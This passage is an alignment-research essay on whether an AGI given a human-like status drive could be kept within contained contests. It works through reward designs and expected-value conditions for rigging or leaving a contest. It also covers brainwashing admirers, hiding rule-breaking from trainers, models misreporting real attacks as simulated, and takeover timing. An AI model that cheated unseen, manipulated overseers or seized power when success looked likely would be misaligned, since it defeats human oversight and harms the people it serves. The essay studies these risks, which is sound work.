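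It is hard to predict what a group will admire. Byrnes writes that Approval Reward leads to "semi-arbitrary status games", in which people care about something only because the people around them do. Thirteen-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels proud to wear them, and proud to mock a stranger in tight ones. The regulars at a chess club might admire a reckless sacrifice more than a dull win, and despise anyone who plays fast games online. An AGI that wanted their admiration could come to share that taste and that contempt along with their interest in chess.

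### Did evolution aim people at status?

Evolution favours genes that spread, but it did not make people want to spread their genes, which is why so many use contraception. Some writers on AI alignment think it succeeded much better at making people want status. People plan for years to gain prestige, and they seek it on internet forums where nobody can see anyone's face. Evolution apparently tied male sexual desire to visible signs of fertility and not to fertility itself, since a man who finds a woman attractive does not usually stop when he learns that she is infertile. Nobody can list the visible signs of status in the same way, because they differ between cultures and keep changing, and people keep up with the changes.

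Critics reply that people also put enormous effort into improving video-game characters, which hardly benefits them outside the game. They also suspect that the aim looks good only because we call whatever people ended up seeking "status".

Byrnes doubts that the brain needs a concept of status. A schoolboy may want to sit with the popular children at lunch and dream of being a film star at dinner. An observer could describe both as wanting status, but the boy's brain may simply mark each imagined future as desirable, without any idea that connects them. On this view, the pleasure of being liked is innate, and people learn which situations bring it. People could in future get this pleasure without gaining status, for example if they became addicted to digital friends whose flattery made them feel admired.

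Both sides can explain why people took readily to chess ratings and forum points, which did not exist when the drive evolved. An AGI with a similar drive would therefore probably come to care about a contest its designers invented, provided the people it admired cared about it too. The same flexibility would let it come to care about something else instead. If the AGI's mind contained a single concept of status, designers might find it and tie it to a contest. If Byrnes is right, there may be no such concept, and designers would have to control whose approval the AGI feels, when it feels it, and what else it enjoys.

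### Four designs

Designers could try to tie a status drive to chosen achievements in at least four ways. Byrnes proposed some of the components for a different purpose, and the rest is a reconstruction from his account of how social rewards work.

| Design | What the reward function scores as good | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Approval during the contest | Anyone's approval, but only while a contest is running | Reconstruction |
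| Chosen admirers | Approval from people the programmers select | Byrnes |
| Pride that grows from liking the work | The work itself, as well as approval | Byrnes, for truth-seeking; reconstruction for contests |
| Shared results | Approval for what a team achieves together | Reconstruction |

### Approval during the contest

The programmers could add a switch so that admiration earns the AGI 10 points during a chess tournament and nothing at other times. Suppose that each time people admire the AGI, it moves its estimate of how good admiration is halfway towards the reward it just received. After three rounds of applause during the tournament, the estimate has risen from 0 to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. After the tournament, the AGI explains one of its games to a visitor. If this seems to the AGI like the same kind of event, it will want to impress the visitor almost as much as it wanted the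 applause.

If the AGI's desires keep changing between tournaments, three unrewarded compliments will reduce the estimate to about 4.4, 2.2 and 1.1. The AGI will eventually learn to tell tournaments from everything else and to want admiration only during them. That would confine its status seeking to tournaments, but Approval Reward also teaches an agent to be honest and follow norms. Those habits would fade between tournaments too, leaving an AGI that is courteous only during tournaments and otherwise doesn't care what anyone thinks of it. It would also have a reason to prolong tournaments as much as possible or to interfere with the switch.

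If the programmers instead stop the AGI's desires from changing between tournaments, the estimate stays at 8.75. The AGI keeps its manners but also keeps wanting admiration wherever it can get it. A switch based on time can't separate the manners from the desire for admiration, because a single reward produced both.

### Chosen admirers

Byrnes would have the AGI watch many hours of video so that it forms its own concepts of human emotions. The programmers would then find those concepts in the learned model and label them so that the reward function could use them. The AGI would also talk to real people, who would set it problems and say "great!" when it solved them. An ordinary video classifier could limit the reward to people the programmers had chosen. Byrnes notes that parents have no such control over whom their teenagers admire. For a chess contest, the programmers might choose an arbiter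 who cares a lot about fair play.

Pride would then develop by the route that *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* calls "person-first". Byrnes's example is Bob, whose best friends and favourite celebrities all love wine. When Bob talks about wine, his friends are visibly pleased, which rewards him. Later, when he is alone with a bottle and a book about Burgundy, he can imagine their pleasure. In time he becomes proud of being a connoisseur, even if he never much liked the taste.

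This route is weak because programmers can choose the admirer but not which of the admirer's preferences the AGI will learn to satisfy. Suppose they choose Hugh, who values honesty. Sometimes Hugh approves because the AGI has been honest, and sometimes because it has told him something pleasant that he did not check. Hugh shows approval in both cases, and they have nothing else in common, so the AGI learns to seek his approval. Byrnes expects the result to be an AGI with an ordinary status drive, "happy to lie, cheat, and steal" for approval.

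In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes is fairly sure that the AGI would learn to avoid getting caught before it learned to be honest. He argues that honesty isn't the simpler idea, because the AGI needs to know what Hugh believes both to avoid misleading him and to avoid getting caught, and Hugh gets annoyed only when he catches it. If Byrnes is right, the programmers couldn't stop the AGI's desires from changing after it learned honesty but before it learned to avoid getting caught.

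*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) gives a more hopeful account of admiration. In its example, Alex greatly admires Hugh and would love his good opinion. Alex could please Hugh by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But while Alex is still considering the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. The plan immediately feels bad, so he drops it. Byrnes adds that Alex might go ahead anyway if he had strong enough reasons to.

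A commenter objected that the people he knew of in philosophy and long-term strategy mainly wanted approval from real people, and that nothing corrects imagined approval if it drifts from what is good. Byrnes answered that he was not offering a plan. He argued that if even a few people sometimes act on pride when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it, then brains can do this, and he wants to find out how.

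Both accounts could be true of the same AGI. It might reject a crude lie because the imagined Hugh would hate it, yet learn from the real Hugh's smiles that a little exaggeration does no harm. After enough of those smiles, the imagined Hugh might stop objecting to exaggeration.

### Pride that grows from liking the work

Byrnes prefers a "desire-first" route, in which Bob starts out loving the taste of wine. He thinks this can turn into pride in more than one way. For example, Bob may hear someone talk enthusiastically about wine, find it exciting and begin to admire the speaker. Approval Reward then makes him proud to be a connoisseur, because his new heroes would admire that.

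Bob's own pleasure in wine may also affect his sense of how other people feel about it. Byrnes knows an eight-year-old who begs him to watch a video-game battle and is overjoyed when he does, even after hearing that Byrnes does not care whether the boy wins. Byrnes used to explain this as a mistaken belief that other people share one's tastes. That would be a poor foundation for an AGI, because a clever one would soon correct the mistake. He now leans towards thinking that thoughts about one's own tastes and other people's interfere with each other even when the belief is accurate, which would be more likely to last. He is still quite uncertain and considers the question important to settle.

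He would use the route to make an AGI proud of finding and sharing the truth. It would go roughly like this:

1. The reward function scores confusion as bad and new understanding as good, whether or not anyone is watching.
2. The AGI comes to enjoy working things out, and to admire people who explain things clearly and correctly.
3. Approval Reward makes it proud to be that kind of agent itself.
4. It therefore wants to tell people what it has found, even when they would rather hear something else.

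Only the last two steps make the AGI safer. Any agent with a goal will try to avoid confusion, because confused agents fail. Byrnes wants scrupulous honesty around other people, and he believes he acquired his own this way. He hardly minds annoying someone by disagreeing in public, as long as he is confident he is right.

He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" and would use it to advise people on how to protect the world from a superintelligence that escapes control. He assumes that one group has already built a brain-like AGI with ruthless motives, and that other groups will build their own within a year or two. The adviser could read every book and website but not change them, and it would discuss people's options with them. An AGI that wanted to please its users would give them a plan that sounded good. Even one that was proud of being helpful might do this, because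 most people don't think it is kind or helpful to keep pressing a disagreement.

Byrnes's proposal is the most detailed published account of how an AGI's pride might attach to a chosen achievement, although it involves no contest and he did not design it to contain rivalry. A designer could try the same steps with an innate liking for elegant proofs or well-played chess. The liking would need care, because loving the work does not include caring about people. Byrnes thinks that curiosity alone makes an AGI's motives more dangerous. An AGI that loved chess more than anything might take other people's computers to analyse more positions, and be proud of the analysis.

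Byrnes says of the truth-seeking AGI, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but recommends it because every alternative he can think of seems worse. The AGI might be wrong or stumped, or people might ignore it. It might escape and take charge if it cared too much about the future, or work on the wrong things if it cared too little. He suspects that he likes the idea partly because the AGI would resemble him. The mechanism also troubles him, because nobody who knew about algorithms but had never met a human would try to produce honesty by letting a dislike of confusion interfere with a system for tracking other people's feelings. He can't decide whether such a contraption would break down in unfamiliar conditions or only looks like a contraption because nobody yet has the right theory.

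One critic asked how the AGI would choose which truths to pursue. People could investigate endless questions, and the critic suspects that they choose among them by unconsciously calculating status. If so, anyone who copied the temperament of honest, argumentative researchers would copy their status drive too. Byrnes agrees that status motivates people, sometimes strongly, but he thinks it explains less than the critic suggests. People sometimes defend a principle even when they expect everyone to scorn them for it. He would also give the AGI some long-term goals, which could guide its choice of questions.

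### Shared results

The cooperative version of the proposal needs a reward for what a team achieves. Suppose an AGI works with a group of doctors to rid a district of malaria. The programmers could make the reward function ignore praise for the AGI alone and respond only when people are pleased with the whole team, so the AGI would gain nothing from exaggerating its own part.

This design runs into the symbol grounding problem again. Approval Reward depends on another person feeling good while thinking about me, which an innate circuit can perhaps detect from eye contact and tone of voice. But "the team" is a learned concept, whose members may change every month. A simpler reward might respond whenever the AGI's human partners were happy together. However, false good news about malaria would make the partners just as happy as true good news, and they might be the people least likely to question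 it.

The AGI could also count the wrong agents as its teammates. Another commenter on Byrnes's post about Alex and Hugh asked what would happen if an AI sought approval from its own copies instead of from people. Its values could drift along with theirs. Programmers could make the reward respond only to human faces and voices, but the AGI might then treat its AI partners as tools. They could also give the reward only when an outside survey found fewer cases of malaria. That would make it harder to gain from false reports, but the AGI would then be motivated by the survey's figures and very little by pride in the team.

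### Whether to keep updating

All four designs depend on when the AGI's desires may change. In *Perils*, Byrnes distinguishes learning facts from gaining desires. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda doesn't change what someone wants, while trying a new activity and loving it does. An AGI has to keep learning facts to be useful, but programmers could slow or stop changes to its desires.

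Byrnes finds both choices unacceptable. If the desires keep changing, they fit the reward more and more closely, including its mistakes. An AGI that learned from human feedback might eventually kidnap people's families to get better feedback. If the desires stop changing, they don't adjust as the AGI learns more about the world. Suppose an AGI has learned to value fair play in matches between single players, then discovers that it can run 10,000 copies of itself on one game. Its old idea of fair play does not cover this, and if its reactions are frozen, it has no way to find out how it ought to feel about the case. A person would think the case over and consult their conscience, but the AGI might form a preference almost at random.

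Human compassion seems to avoid part of the problem by changing only at certain times. Byrnes imagines that an all-powerful being offers to give his spouse a bubble tea if he lets it destroy a distant planet of happy aliens. He would refuse, even though he has never met the aliens, they could never punish him, and nobody would ever know. He thinks his brain learned to recognize suffering when other people were present and does not unlearn this when they are absent, so the thought of the aliens still hurts.

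A contest's scoreboard depends entirely on what the judges can see. An AGI that broke a rule unseen would lose nothing, and if it won as a result, the reward would strengthen its tendency to break rules. Byrnes argues that rewards of this kind lead to scheming. A safer reward would also have to depend on what the AGI was thinking, as compassion does, so programmers would again have to find and label the right concepts.

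Byrnes tentatively suggests that an AGI's desires should mostly keep changing, as people's do. He would rely on the AGI to look ahead and protect the values it cared about. His truth-seeking AGI would also postpone some of the difficulty, since people could ask it about a new technology before anyone had built it. But he warns that hard thinking about philosophy might overturn an AGI's concepts even if nothing in the world had changed.

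### After the training ends

If an AGI's desires keep changing, years of training in well-run contests may have little lasting effect. Byrnes compares programmers to parents. A child may behave as the parents wish at home, then move to a distant city and find that other habits suit them better. He suggests assuming, as a starting point, that an AGI's "childhood" hardly matters in the long run. Its lasting habits would depend on its reward function and on what the real world rewards.

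An AGI that had learned to seek admiration at chess would notice, once it was working among people, that they admire company founders and presidents much more than chess players. People would respond more warmly when it talked about running things than about endgames, and its interests would shift in that direction without anyone trying to corrupt it.

Byrnes qualifies this comparison. Children raised in very different cultures do become adults with different ideas of a good life. An AGI might also do something irreversible before its early training had worn off, or change its own code to make its early desires permanent. It could also protect those desires by avoiding experiences that might change them, just as Byrnes has never smoked because he does not want to start craving cigarettes. An AGI that was proud of playing fair could avoid situations in which cheating would be rewarded, but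 one that had secretly come to enjoy cheating could avoid situations in which its trainers might train this out of it.

The desire-first design has an advantage here, because a reward function that scores understanding as good will go on doing so after release, even when nobody is there to praise the AGI. Chosen admirers would also keep their influence, but Hugh might die or change his mind about what he admires. The tournament switch would be the weakest of the four designs, because an AGI with a full-time job would spend very little of its time in tournaments.

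### Leaving the drive out

Given how many ways this could fail, designers might prefer not to give an AGI a wish for status at all. Byrnes lists status-seeking, along with bloodlust and teenage angst, among the human traits that designers probably don't want. Some unwanted traits, such as the separate drive to feel feared, look fairly easy to omit. *Social status part 2/2* argues that people become leaders because of this drive and the wish to feel liked or admired, rather than an innate drive to lead. An AGI without the drive to feel feared would have less reason to threaten anyone, though it might still end up in charge because people admired it.

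Spite is a harder case because Byrnes thinks it shares a circuit with compassion. In his model, the brain rates each person somewhere between friend and enemy. People feel good when a friend is happy and bad when an enemy is, and they want to please their friends but provoke their enemies. Programmers could permanently set the rating so that everyone counts as a friend. Byrnes thinks sympathy for victims and ordinary planning would still be enough for the AGI to oppose bullies.

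Fixing the rating so that an AGI could not feel spite might also make it fail to recognise spite in others, because an agent understands another person's feeling partly by having a faint version of it. Byrnes says the AGI may need a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training. A commenter doubted that the halves would separate, expecting that whatever taught an AGI to treat some people as allies would also teach it to treat others as adversaries. Nobody has yet located the cells that Byrnes thinks are responsible, so the circuit may not exist in the form he describes.

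Spite may also play a part in enforcing rules. A reader pointed out to Byrnes that a wish for approval can explain why people obey a norm, but not why anyone first punished those who broke it. Byrnes replied that anger probably came first. In his account, people got angry with those who made their lives worse, others learned to read anger as a sign of what someone valued, and punishing offenders then became a way to win approval. An AGI with no anger could still copy the custom of punishing rule-breakers from people, though in a contest it might not need to if human referees could do the punishing.

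Status-seeking is the hardest of these traits to remove because, in Byrnes's theory, the desires to get credit, be admired and follow norms all come from Approval Reward in the same way. Removing Approval Reward would eliminate all three, along with the pride that might keep an AGI honest when nobody was checking. The AGI would still have Sympathy Reward, which on its own could lead it to drug everyone into bliss.

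Some psychopaths seem to have almost no wish for admiration, and their conduct does not suggest that lacking that wish makes an agent harmless. But Byrnes thinks they also have very little sympathy, so they can't show how an agent with sympathy but without that wish would behave.

He would therefore keep Approval Reward and try to direct it, mostly by the desire-first route. He would also keep some approval from real people, despite the risk of flattery, because it can encourage good things such as respect for democratic fairness. He does not know how strong each motive should be.

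Byrnes treats play as a separate drive and sees basically no use for it in making AGI safe. Someone who wanted to build contained contests might disagree, since children compete hard at games and soon forget the results. But nobody has worked out how to write a drive to play into a reward function, or whether an AGI with that drive would recognize when a game was over.

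## Would a far more capable agent stay within the contest?

A human competitor who refuses to accept a result usually runs into somebody stronger, such as a police officer or an angry crowd. An AGI far more capable than people might not. The argument that it would abandon a contained contest has four premises:

1. The AGI wants standing.
2. The contest offers only part of the standing it could have.
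3. With enough power, it could get more by rigging the contest or leaving it.
4. Nothing else it wants outweighs the extra standing.

If all four are true, the AGI will rig the contest or leave. It could do this without malice, while still caring a great deal about what people think of it.

The proposal is about an AGI with a status drive, so it assumes the first premise. But that premise doesn't specify how much status the AGI wants, or whether it could ever have enough.

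The second premise is hard to deny. Organisers keep the stakes of a contained contest low so that losing is bearable, and a low-stakes contest seldom makes anyone very famous. An AGI might also create new admiration. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes suggests that a superintelligence that had brainwashed people into adoring it might then alter their brains so that they could adore it more than any human has ever adored anything. If such adoration counts as standing, the standing available outside the contest has no obvious limit.

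### When the outside prize is larger

The condition under which a defeated party accepts an election result assumed a single prize, because the party would win the same office by votes or by force. A contained contest has one prize inside it, A, and another outside it, B. The AGI stays if

d·q·A ≥ p·B − c

Here q is the AGI's chance of winning the next contest, d is a discount for waiting, p is the chance that rigging or leaving the contest would work, and c is the harm the AGI would suffer by trying.

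Suppose the AGI is certain to win the next chess tournament and values that future win at 90% of a win today. If it leaves the contest instead, it has a 99% chance of succeeding but suffers 10 units of harm either way. If both prizes are worth 100 units, staying is worth 90 and leaving is worth 99 − 10 = 89, so the AGI stays by a narrow margin.

| What changes | Value of staying | Value of leaving | The AGI |
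|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 89 | stays |
| Outside prize is 1,000 | 90 | 980 | leaves |
| Outside prize is 1,000 and the AGI doesn't mind waiting | 100 | 980 | leaves |
| Outside prize is 1,000 and inside prize is 500 | 450 | 980 | leaves |
| Outside prize is 1,000 and leaving does 500 worth of harm | 90 | 490 | leaves |
| Outside prize is 1,000 and leaving has a 10% chance of success | 90 | 90 | stays |

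In this example the AGI already wins every tournament, so helping it win could not keep it in the contest. It will leave if the outside prize is worth more than about 101. Counting every future tournament, not just the next one, raises the value of staying to 900, which is still less than 980. The size of the outside prize therefore matters much more than the AGI's success inside the contest.

The last row describes an AGI that is not yet very powerful. It may compete politely for years while its chance of success outside the contest is below 10%. If its abilities then grow and the chance rises to 20%, it will leave the contest, although its desires have not changed. Its developers could not rely on its good record, because an AGI that loved chess and one that was waiting for a better chance would have the same record.

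Developers can reduce p by guarding the AGI closely, and increase c by threatening to shut it down. Both methods work badly on an agent that can outwit its guards. The remaining option is to change B, which depends partly on what the AGI counts as standing.

### Whether manufactured admiration counts

A chess player who threatened to blow up the hall might win the trophy, but nobody would admire her for it. If an AGI wanted prestige and did not want to be feared, it would gain nothing from threats, and the third premise would fail for that way of leaving the contest. Nero also seems to have wanted real victories, but he still bribed his rivals.

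Threats are the crudest method, however. If a superintelligence altered people's brains to make them admire it, their admiration would be sincere and as strong as anyone else's. Approval Reward responds to other people's feelings, so it would respond to this admiration too. Prestige is supposed to be freely given, but that would not restrain an AGI that had learned to want the feeling of being admired.

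Whether a far more capable agent would want to reshape people depends on whose opinion it consults when it plans. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* explains this with an idea from the AI researcher Abram Demski. A program that tries to get the highest possible output from scoring software has a reason to edit the software so that it gives higher scores. If the program instead judges every plan with the current software, the plan to edit it scores badly, because editing achieves nothing that the current version rewards.

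The same change could protect people. An agent that wants a high rating from Hugh has a reason to brainwash him. If it instead judges each plan by what Hugh would think of it today, brainwashing gets a terrible rating. Byrnes thinks human pride works in this second way, which is why Alex feels bad as soon as he considers tricking Hugh. An AGI with that kind of pride would find admiration gained by manipulation worthless or even repellent.

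Demski saw two difficulties. A person considers several plans a second, so no real human could rate all of an AGI's plans, and the AGI would have to consult its own learned model of Hugh, which could be wrong. Hugh may also have no opinion about a plan he can't understand. Byrnes's example is a plan to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", which is invented jargon. Similarly, a chess arbiter would be appalled by bribery but might have no reaction to a scheme too complicated to follow. One commenter suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that the imagined person could understand, which might help if such explanations exist.

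An AGI could also change its admirers so gradually that no single step would appal anyone. Byrnes discusses a similar danger in *Notes*, where an AGI respects society's norms but slowly shifts them until they permit what it wants. He answers that a wish to be decent need not be short-sighted. Human culture drifts because nobody steers it, whereas a single powerful AGI could notice where its own conduct was leading and object. He then questions whether this answer is consistent, since pride was supposed to be safe because it does not involve pursuing distant results, and the answer relies on it to guard against bad ones. He concludes that the problem is not hopeless in principle, but that designers would have to balance the AGI's motives, and nobody knows the right balance.

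For a status drive, the gradual route might look innocent. Each year the AGI could encourage people to admire whatever it did best, much as artists change their audiences' taste.

### A runner who could take a taxi

The fourth premise fails if the AGI wants something more than it wants extra standing, such as to play the game properly. Three writers on games have described what playing properly might involve, and their ideas are easier to compare using a single case. A marathon runner is alone on a quiet road when an empty taxi pulls up. It could take her most of the way to the finish ahead of everyone else, and she is sure that nobody would find out.

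The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), called playing a game a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. The goal of a race is to cross a line first, which anyone can describe without mentioning the rules. The rules forbid the easiest ways of doing so, and players accept them because there would be no race without them. A runner who took a taxi to the finish line would not have run a marathon, so the taxi is useless to her if she wants to win one.

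This explains what winning means, but it does not give her a reason to care more about winning than about the medal. Fred Lorz could win a marathon honestly, and did in Boston in 1905. But at the Olympics the year before, he dropped out of the marathon, rode about 11 miles in a car, and jogged into the stadium to great applause. When officials challenged him, he said it had been a joke.

The Dutch historian Johan Huizinga distinguished two kinds of rule-breaker in *Homo Ludens* (1938). A cheat pretends to play and still acknowledges the game, while a spoilsport refuses to take it seriously and ruins it for everyone. Huizinga noticed that players forgive cheats more readily, because a spoilsport shows them how fragile their game is. The runner in the taxi would be a cheat, but one who sat down halfway and told the others that running was pointless would be a spoilsport.

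An AGI that rigged a contest would be a cheat in this sense, and one that left would be a spoilsport. The cheat needs the audience to keep believing in the contest, so it has reason to protect the contest's reputation and hide the rigging. The spoilsport would be easier to notice but perhaps harder to stop. Huizinga wrote that spoilsports sometimes form a new community with its own rules, and an AGI people already admired could probably take much of the audience with it.

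In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes people who play to win from "striving players", who try to win so they can enjoy the struggle. In the party game Twister, falling over is fun, but only if everyone was honestly trying to stay up. Striving players take on the wish to win for the length of the game and then drop it. A striving runner would refuse the taxi because she came to run the miles. A runner who wanted a real win would also refuse it.

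The runner who gets in is the one who wants people to believe she won. A status drive is much closer to that wish than to the other two. Suits and Nguyen describe motives that could defeat the fourth premise, but designers would have to add them to the status drive.

A love of struggle might also fade as the AGI became more capable, because beating humans would no longer be a struggle. It could handicap itself, as strong chess players do when they start a game without their queen. Or it could look for a harder challenge outside the contest, such as running a country.

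### Honesty when nobody can catch the agent

Pride is the other motive that could keep the runner out of the taxi. In *Notes*, Byrnes asks whether pride in being honest depends on some small chance of exposure. He presents the question as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist on his shoulders.

The pessimist argues that Approval Reward can produce cooperation only among people of similar power, who can shame each other. When Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed, and he can picture this because it might happen. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody could detect, so the idea of being caught in one would make no sense to it.

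The optimist points out that people also try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character. They can't be doing this to win approval from a cartoon character, and they have no reason to brainwash one. The pessimist mentions fans who write stories in which their hero compliments them, but the optimist thinks this is rare.

The pessimist next argues that imagined approval works only for a while. People tend to start behaving strangely or badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others, so pride may need regular contact with people who can object. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, because he had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that if humans do need such contact, engineers might find the cause and remove it from an AGI. The pessimist doubts this, because without correction the AGI's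 old reactions would fit the world less and less well as its understanding changed.

The optimist then argues that Byrnes's shame seems to be a fear of failing by his own standard, in private as well as in public. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person would not much mind, but he readily annoys people by disagreeing with them in public. Someone who was simply avoiding disapproval would do the reverse. A commenter replied that Byrnes may be comfortable with disagreement because he expects people to eventually agree with him, in which case disagreeing would be a slower way of seeking approval.

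Byrnes sides mostly with the optimist, as long as the pride develops in the right way, preferably from an innate dislike of confusion. The evidence is thin because it comes largely from the introspection of one man, who has never had the power to lie without risk. Lee is also a poor test. He still had to deal with elections and stronger foreign governments, and opponents whom his government held for years without trial might have disputed that he was humble.

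Pride also depends on what an agent admits to itself. In the cybersecurity exercises of 2026, Claude models kept attacking real computers while writing that the computers were simulated. An AGI could similarly break a rule and still think highly of itself by deciding that the rule did not apply.

In the condition for staying, pride adds to c, the harm of leaving, and the AGI can't escape this added harm by overpowering anyone. With an outside prize of 1,000, it would stay if cheating did 900 worth of damage to its self-respect. If the prize were 10,000, the same damage would be far too small to keep it in the contest. A large enough prize will always outweigh pride of a fixed strength, so either the prize must become worthless to the AGI when it cheats to get it, or the AGI must stop wanting more at some point.

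### A drive that can be satisfied

A hungry person doesn't value ten dinners ten times as much as one. If a status drive worked like hunger, the prize outside the contest would be worth less to the agent. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley apply a version of this idea to money and computing power. They suggest training AIs to be risk-averse, so that an AI would rather have $40 for certain than an even chance of $100 or nothing.

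In their main example, the value that an AI places on w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The value given by this formula rises quickly at first and never exceeds 1, so the whole universe is worth barely more to the AI than a few hundred dollars. Suppose it must choose between a 50% chance of taking over the universe and a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. It will cooperate for about $394, equivalent to a wage of roughly ten cents a day. The AI would not take bigger risks as it grew richer, because with this formula its choices between gambles do not depend on what it already has.

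Nobody appears to have worked this out for admiration, but a similar curve greatly changes the chess example. Suppose the AGI's satisfaction with s units of standing is 100 × (1 − e^(−0.05s)). The inside prize of 100 now gives it 99.3 units of satisfaction, and the outside prize of 1,000 gives it just under 100. Staying is worth 89.4 and leaving is worth 89, so it stays. It now leaves only if its chance of success outside passes about 99.4%, up from 10% before.

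The example still assumes that the AGI is sure to win honestly. Forethought's AI receives a wage, but a competitor can lose. If the AGI has a 60% chance of winning fairly and a 95% chance of winning with a trick, the trick is the safer way to the same modest prize, so a satiable drive does not help. Forethought notes a related fault in AIs that are too risk-averse, which would steal $10 with near certainty rather than take a fair chance of $394. Organisers could reduce this problem by honouring everyone who competes fairly and giving the winner only a little more.

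A satisfied agent may also worry about staying satisfied. People who have just eaten still store food for later, and an AGI content with modest admiration might seize power to make sure it never lost that admiration. In the comments on *Risk-Averse AIs*, one reader objected that a strong enough AI would reduce its risks most by taking over.

Forethought answers with an example in which there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that only a successful AI takeover would prevent. A takeover attempt has a 50% chance of success, so if the AI attempts one, there is a 10% chance that the catastrophe happens and the AI has gained nothing. If it cooperates, the chance of catastrophe stays at 20%, but in just over half of those cases people pay the AI early enough for it to spend the money on what it wants. The chance that the catastrophe happens and the AI has gained nothing is then 9.8%. A risk-averse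 AI cares most about avoiding that outcome, so it cooperates.

Thornley calls this "banking" and thinks almost every goal allows it. An AI that wants paperclips can make some before disaster strikes. Admiration may be harder to bank. An AGI that wanted many years of admiration could bank each year as it passed, but one that wanted a lasting good name could lose everything in a late scandal. Pride in one's reputation seems closer to wanting a lasting good name.

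Developers would also have to train this caution on small gambles and hope that it held for enormous ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor et al., 2026) tested this on small language models. Before training, the main model chose a safe option labelled "Cooperate" in 2% of gambles with astronomically high stakes. After training on low stakes, it did so in about 70% with the two best methods, 52% with another and 39% with a fourth. The result is encouraging, but a model that still takes the risky option about three times in ten, even with the best methods, is not a reliable safeguard. The models were also answering written questions about gambles, which is very different from having a real opportunity to seize power.

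### Advice that nobody can check

Byrnes doubts that risk aversion would help with the most important work. Suppose people ask a risk-averse AI how to stop some other company's superintelligence from destroying everyone, and they can't tell good advice from bad. In his example, the AI has three options:

| Option | Result for the AI |
|---|---|
| Rebel | 50% chance of ruling the universe, 50% chance of no pay and then destruction |
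| Give pleasing but useless advice | $500 now, then destruction |
| Give honest advice | X% chance of $500 and survival, otherwise no pay and then destruction |

Honest advice is better than rebelling only if people are more than 50% likely to accept it. Making the AI care more about the $500 does not change this and makes the useless advice more attractive.

In the comments on *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley replied that Byrnes had assumed people would pay only for advice they liked. They could instead pay the AI for following instructions and doing nothing suspicious, whatever they thought of its advice, and add a bonus if they survived and later judged the advice good. The AI would then get the $500 whether or not its advice was honest, but only honest advice could earn the bonus. Rebelling would risk the $500 for a prize the AI hardly values.

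This seems a good answer, provided the AI trusts people to pay. A contest could copy it by giving competitors modest recognition at once and a further honour if their work holds up for years. Nobel committees often wait decades before rewarding a discovery.

Byrnes's other objection is harder to answer. In the comments on *Notes*, he imagines an AI running 100 copies of itself, each with its own income and an untraceable bank account. An offer of $500 would mean little to this AI because it has many other ways to earn money. A defender of the plan replied that a risk-averse AI would value the offer just as much no matter how rich it was. But Byrnes thinks that once an AI can act without anyone checking, it can take what it wants at no risk. He adds that people who check every plan may reject good ones, but if they approve plans they don't understand, the AI could escape their control.

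Admiration might have an advantage over money as a reward, because an AGI can earn dollars anywhere but can get Hugh's respect only from Hugh. That would give Hugh some influence even over a very powerful AGI, as long as the AGI did not want respect from a version of Hugh that it had altered.

Risk aversion also doesn't make an AI kind. Byrnes warns that a ruthless AGI afraid of getting caught will wait until it has a very good plan, and another critic of Forethought's proposal thinks paying AIs might only delay takeover attempts until they are likelier to succeed. Forethought accepts that payment would not restrain an AI that was nearly certain of success, but hopes people could use the delay to get help from weaker AIs in making later ones safe. A far more capable agent might be confident enough to attempt a takeover anyway. According to Thornley, the AI in the main example, whose salary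 is worth $800 in total, would do so only if it put its chance of success above 99.97%.
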